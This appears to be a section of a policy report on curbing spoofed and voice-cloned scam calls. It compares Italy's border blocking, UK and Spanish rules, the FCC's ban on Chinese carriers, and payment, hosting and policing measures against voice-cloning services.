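The May 2026 notice would use vetting and signing for foreign calls, as it does for domestic ones. If the stricter vetting list applied in full, gateway providers would find foreign companies harder to check than US ones, because the enforcement records may be in another language or not public. Exempting gateway providers from the proposed duty to block unsigned internet calls would also leave the border as the easiest place for unsigned calls to enter.

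### Blocking domestic numbers at the border

Some countries block many calls from abroad that show a domestic number. Agcom, Italy's communications regulator, requires carriers to block calls from abroad that show an Italian landline number, reasoning that a call from an Italian landline is unlikely to arrive from another country. Mobile numbers are harder to screen because an Italian on holiday in Greece may be calling home. According to Agcom's *Delibera 271/25/CONS*, the carrier that receives the call uses a software interface to ask the mobile operators whether the number's user is roaming.

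On 19 August 2025, Italy began blocking calls from abroad that spoofed Italian landline numbers, and it added mobile numbers on 19 November. Carriers blocked about 1.3 million calls a day during the landline phase, according to Madeddu's *Aggressive telemarketing, 43 million calls filtered since 19 August*.

The most often quoted figure for the mobile phase, 7.5 million blocked calls a day, is an early count from Il Sole 24 Ore's *Harassing phone calls, 7.5 million blocked every day with new Agcom filter*. Agcom later reported 49.3 million blocked calls showing Italian mobile numbers from 19 to 30 November, or 4.1 million a day (LaPresse, 2025). Agcom told parliament in July 2026 that the total had passed 90 million by the end of December, which implies only about 1.3 million a day during December. Carriers also blocked more than 30 million calls showing landline or irregular numbers over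 the same six weeks.

The fall in blocked calls is probably good news. The filter counts attempts, which should drop as callers learn that spoofing no longer works. Some of the fall may also reflect the Christmas holidays.

### Where the callers went

LaPresse also reported what happened to the other calls, and its figures are the best available evidence of displacement. They evidently count calls arriving from abroad. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

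| Millions of calls a day | 1–18 November | 19–30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Showing an Italian mobile number | 26.8 | 7.4 |
| Showing a foreign number | 6.6 | 23.8 |
| Both kinds together | 33.4 | 31.2 |
| Both kinds, after blocking | 33.4 | 27.1 |

Calls showing Italian mobile numbers fell by 19.4 million a day, while calls showing foreign numbers rose by 17.2 million. Nearly nine-tenths of the drop therefore reappeared under foreign numbers, either spoofed or real. The totals include legitimate calls, and the comparison covers only 12 days after the change, but it is hard to think of another reason for foreign-number calls to more than triple overnight.

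The filter can still help despite displacement on this scale, because people are less likely to answer foreign numbers. *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026), published by the UK regulator Ofcom, reports a February 2026 survey in which 24 percent of phone users said they were likely to answer an unrecognized UK mobile number, 17 percent a withheld number and 8 percent a foreign number with an unfamiliar country code. If Italians answered at the same rates, the calls in the table would have produced about 7 million answers a day before the filter and 2.7 million after it, a fall of about 60 percent. This estimate is rough, since people do not always do what they tell a survey. Callers could also make up the difference by dialing about three times as many numbers, which costs them very little.

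Some of the remaining spoofing seems to come from inside Italy. Agcom told parliament that complaints mostly concern calls that start there, which investigators can trace to a telephone company and sometimes to an unlicensed call center. This is an improvement for the regulator, because the people responsible are within its reach.

Other substitutes are harder to measure. Ofcom describes fraudsters who use UK SIM cards briefly and then discard them, often running many at once in SIM farms. The UK is responding with volume limits on pay-as-you-go cards, according to MLex's *Mobile phone providers face new UK rules for cracking down on scammers* (2026). In South Africa, police seized more than 1,000 SIM cards in an INTERPOL operation. These cases show that fraudsters use real numbers in bulk, but not how many switched to them because of border blocking. Japanese fraudsters commonly start with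 an international call and then move the victim to a video chat on the messaging app Line, which telephone filters don't cover.

### Blocking, withholding or labeling

The United Kingdom already expects phone companies to block most foreign calls showing UK landline numbers, but its rule for mobile numbers is less strict. From 15 July 2027, the first UK company to receive a call from abroad showing a UK mobile number should hide the number, unless the call arrives over a channel that verifies it.

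Ofcom had also considered routing roaming customers' calls through their home networks for checking. It dropped the idea because this would raise costs, which customers would ultimately bear, without adding protection.

Withholding the number seems weaker than blocking the call. In Ofcom's survey, people were more willing to answer a withheld number than a foreign one, and only somewhat less willing to answer it than a UK mobile number. But the survey asked about unrecognized numbers, and a fraudster who has cloned a daughter's voice would rather show her parents her real number. Withholding the number would stop that completely. It would mainly harm travelers whose calls the network cannot verify, because their families would see no number.

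British results so far are less informative than Italian ones. Large phone companies block about 1 percent of the calls entering their networks as suspected scams or nuisance calls, which Ofcom has put at a million a day. In February 2026, 37 percent of phone users still reported a suspicious call in the previous three months. Without a comparable survey from before the landline rules, these figures don't show how much the rules helped.

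Spain and Chile have tried to make legitimate callers easier to recognize. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2025) reports that businesses may make sales and customer-service calls only from geographic numbers, dedicated customer-service numbers, or 800 and 900 numbers. A caller who claims to be a bank but uses a mobile number is therefore suspect, wherever the call started. Chile has required fixed prefixes for commercial calls since August 2025, with 600 for calls the customer requested and 809 for the rest.

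Copying the Italian rule would disrupt ordinary business in the United States. It would block calls from the pharmacy's call center in the Philippines, even though the center has permission to show the pharmacy's number. To get its calls through, the center would have to connect to a US telephone company able to verify the number, which large firms could probably do more easily than small ones.

### The vote on Chinese companies

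On 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US telephone numbers (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). Direct access means getting numbers from the numbering administrator rather than through another telephone company. Earlier orders had barred the same companies from providing international service to the United States.

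The Straits Times' *US plans to ban Chinese telecom firms from direct access* (2026) reported before the vote that direct access is much cheaper for internet calling companies and makes it easier for them to offer advanced features. The plan also covered companies that use equipment from Huawei, ZTE and other firms on the FCC's national security list. FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the decision would strengthen the "first line of defence" against illegal robocallers.

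China's commerce ministry objected three days later. The Straits Times' *China slams ‘malicious’ US ban on telecom firms’ phone number access* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that the FCC acted "without any factual basis" and broke the principles of non-discrimination and fair competition. The ministry asked Washington to revoke the measure and warned that China might respond.

The ministry has an obvious interest, but its point about evidence deserves an answer. The ban has two justifications that need different proof. One is espionage, after Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, stole US call records. That concern could justify excluding state-owned companies even if no robocaller had ever used their numbers. The other is illegal robocalls, where the relevant evidence would be tracebacks and the share of illegal calls made from numbers those companies held. Unless the FCC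 publishes such figures, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the ban reduced illegal calling.

Nine months before the vote, the communications lawyers Patel, Bagg and Tate (2026) made a different complaint about the FCC's order against China Telecom Global. They warned that the agency had given the industry no roadmap for enforcement on national security grounds. A company can correct an incomplete filing, but it is much less clear what it could do to stop being a security risk.

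Despite the ban, a fraudster can still rent US numbers from a company that holds them lawfully. Internet calling companies that lose their authorization for direct access to numbers also do not automatically give up the ones already issued to them. In December 2025, the FCC (2025) was still asking how to reclaim those numbers.

### Is there a gateway for cloned voices?

A foreign company that sells cloned speech over the internet does not send its audio through a US company that must inspect it. But it may depend on US businesses for payments, computing power, app distribution and customers, and any of those businesses could act as a partial gateway.

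Foreign providers can also be regulated at home. Mistral is French and the developers of Qwen are Chinese, so each already has domestic duties, such as the EU's marking rule or China's identity checks. The EU's AI Act also applies to companies outside the Union that sell there. A service that chose its location to avoid such rules is harder to govern.

The table compares the places where regulators could intervene. The ratings are judgments, since nobody appears to have tested these measures on voice cloning.

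| Pressure point | What it could reach | Cost | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment processors | Services that sell by card | Low, since processors already vet merchants | Honest customers lose the service |
| Cloud hosts | Services on rented computers in cooperating countries | Moderate | Unrelated customers may go offline |
| App stores | Phone apps | Low | Small, since websites remain |
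| Search engines | People looking for a tool | Low | Lawful tools may disappear from results |
| Sites that host models | Future downloads of open-weight models | Low | Researchers and disabled users lose access |
| Telephone companies | Calls, whatever tool made the voice | High | Some honest calls fail |
| Messaging platforms | Messages and calls on their own service | High | Loss of privacy if they inspect content |
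| Banks | Transfers, whatever tool made the voice | High | Delays to honest payments |

Cutting off card payments is probably the most promising measure against foreign services. In 2011, Kirill Levchenko and colleagues traced goods advertised in spam and found that a handful of banks handled payments for 95 percent of the pharmaceutical, replica and software products. Cutting off the sellers' payments could hurt them more than closing their websites, which they could quickly replace. A foreign voice-cloning service with many ordinary customers would also suffer from losing card payments, and might add a consent check to keep them.

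The comparison is weaker for a service that sells mainly to criminals. The spam sellers needed card payments from ordinary shoppers, but a criminal buying a voice-cloning tool may be willing to pay in cryptocurrency.

Cloud hosts can shut a service down, but they would have to find out what their customers run, and a determined operator can rent computers elsewhere. Removing a tool from app stores and search results mostly affects people who have not yet found it. This helps against a teenager who wants to imitate a teacher, but does almost nothing against a gang that shares links in a private chat.

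All of these businesses would need to know which services to refuse. A gateway provider can check the FCC's database to see which telephone companies are off limits, but no equivalent exists for voice providers. A government blacklist would need evidence and a right of appeal, for the same reasons the FCC gives telephone companies time to respond. Without those protections, a payment processor might drop every small foreign voice company, guilty or not, to avoid trouble.

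### Models that need no company

Almost none of these controls apply to open-weight models. The best of these models now clone clean recordings about as well as the leading hosted services, and ZONOS3-Mini can do it while running on a phone. They are still weaker on rough recordings, but this matters less in a call because a narrowband line removes much of the detail that distinguishes a good clone from an excellent one.

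Removing a model from a hosting site would prevent new downloads there but would not affect existing copies. Banning the developer would not affect those copies either. If the United States treated the Qwen Team as it has treated China Mobile, anyone who had already downloaded the team's model could keep using it.

Installing a model used to take skill that many people lacked. Altwlkany and colleagues argue that coding assistants now let people with no programming background use software that once required one. Someone can also install the model once and sell access to others, which would again create a hosted service with customers and payments.

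There is very little public evidence about which tools fraudsters use, because neither fraud statistics nor tracebacks identify the software. The best-documented case is the fake Biden recording, which was made with ElevenLabs.

That case is a poor guide to the rest because a hosted service keeps records that let it confirm its role. A clone made on a home computer leaves no account to find. Cases where the tool is identified will therefore tend to involve hosted services, even if most fraudsters use something else.

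Altwlkany and colleagues published 677 robocall recordings in four languages. Detection companies could get a better estimate by testing what share of such audio is synthetic and which products probably made it. They would have to report how well their software recognizes speech from modified open-weight models, or the results would overstate the share made with well-known services. The sample would also miss calls aimed at a single family, which a honeypot is unlikely to receive.

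### Leaving the task to others

Because people can run open-weight models without a voice provider, one option is to focus on telephone companies, messaging platforms and banks instead of voice providers. These companies can act against fraud without knowing how a voice was made. Italy's border filter would block a spoofed call whether the voice came from a person, a hosted service or a model on a laptop.

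Each measure covers only part of the problem. Border filters do not stop calls that start inside the country or on an app. Ofcom has powers over online services as well as telephone companies, so it can respond when fraudsters switch from phone calls to apps, but the FCC's robocall rules do not cover WhatsApp voice calls. Messaging platforms that encrypt conversations cannot easily examine the audio, though they can limit how many strangers a new account contacts.

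Banks see the payment that almost every fraud depends on. Since October 2024, UK banks have generally had to reimburse people tricked into sending domestic transfers, up to £85,000 a claim, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. This gives both banks a strong reason to stop suspicious transfers. But the rule does not cover payments sent abroad, and a cautious bank will delay some legitimate payments. Stopping payments also does not help the victim of a fake political message or a person whose cloned voice appears in a pornographic recording.

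Leaving everything to these companies would also place no burden on the voice provider, which may have had a chance to prevent the clone. Duties on voice providers and delivery companies should complement each other, with most of the effort against organized foreign fraud going into calls and payments.

### Do strict rules at home only move the abuse?

Opponents of strict duties on voice providers can point to Italy, where most of the blocked traffic seems to have returned under foreign numbers. They can add that a hosted service can no longer see what fraudsters do once they leave it. Honest customers may also leave for foreign competitors that ask fewer questions.

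Supporters can cite the same Italian figures, because the callers who switched had to use a less convincing number. Higher costs also matter when a fraud depends on large volumes. If each answered call requires three times as much dialing, some campaigns will become unprofitable.

The Italian result applies only partly to synthetic voices. Callers in Italy switched from a good disguise to a poor one, but a fraudster who switches from a hosted service to a current open-weight model gets a voice that is nearly as good. If nine in ten people refused by a careful voice provider switched to a free model, the provider's check would reduce unauthorized cloning by only about a tenth, because only the remaining people would give up.

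The nine-in-ten figure may understate how many of those people there are. The callers behind Italy's spoofed traffic were running a business and had a strong incentive to adapt within days. Paul Carpenter, who made the Biden recording, was doing a small job for an acquaintance. Someone like him, or a harasser acting on impulse, might not bother to install a model.

Domestic consent checks could also make the remaining offenders easier to identify. As long as most services will clone a voice for anyone who ticks a box to confirm consent, a payment processor has little basis for singling out a foreign service. If the large providers all required good evidence of consent, a service that advertised having no checks would stand out, and refusing its payments would harm fewer honest customers.

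### Cooperation between countries

Police can reach people whom no gateway rule can. Altwlkany and colleagues list several operations:

- In 2024, Korean and Chinese authorities broke up a voice-phishing syndicate and arrested 27 people, as part of an INTERPOL operation called HAECHI V. Investigators attributed losses of 1,511 billion won ($1.1 billion) and more than 1,900 victims to the group.
- INTERPOL's Operation Red Card led to more than 300 arrests across Africa, including the 40 people in South Africa whose SIM cards police seized.
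- In January 2025, police in Abuja, Nigeria, arrested 105 people accused of defrauding Europeans, mainly in the United Kingdom. Four of the suspects were Chinese.

The Korean loss figure is more than three times the researchers' figure for all voice phishing in South Korea in 2024, so it probably covers several years or other kinds of fraud. Arrest counts are also weak evidence that calls declined, since the organizers may hire new callers. But unlike the technical controls, an arrest can stop a group whatever number, voice or payment method it uses.

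Regulators can also cooperate in narrower ways. Singapore and Malaysia signed an agreement in 2024 to work together against telecommunications scams. Countries could also accept one another's call signatures, so that a call signed abroad kept its grade at the border instead of dropping to level C. That requires compatible systems. Canada uses the American system, but China adopted its own caller ID standard, which took effect in November 2024.

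A country that accepts foreign signatures also has to trust the foreign body that punishes false ones. The US Governance Authority has been lenient toward improper attestation, which would give other countries reason to hesitate too. Political disputes add to the difficulty. The Korean case depended on Chinese police, and American investigators may find it harder to get their help if the dispute over telephone numbers leads to the countermeasures Beijing has threatened.
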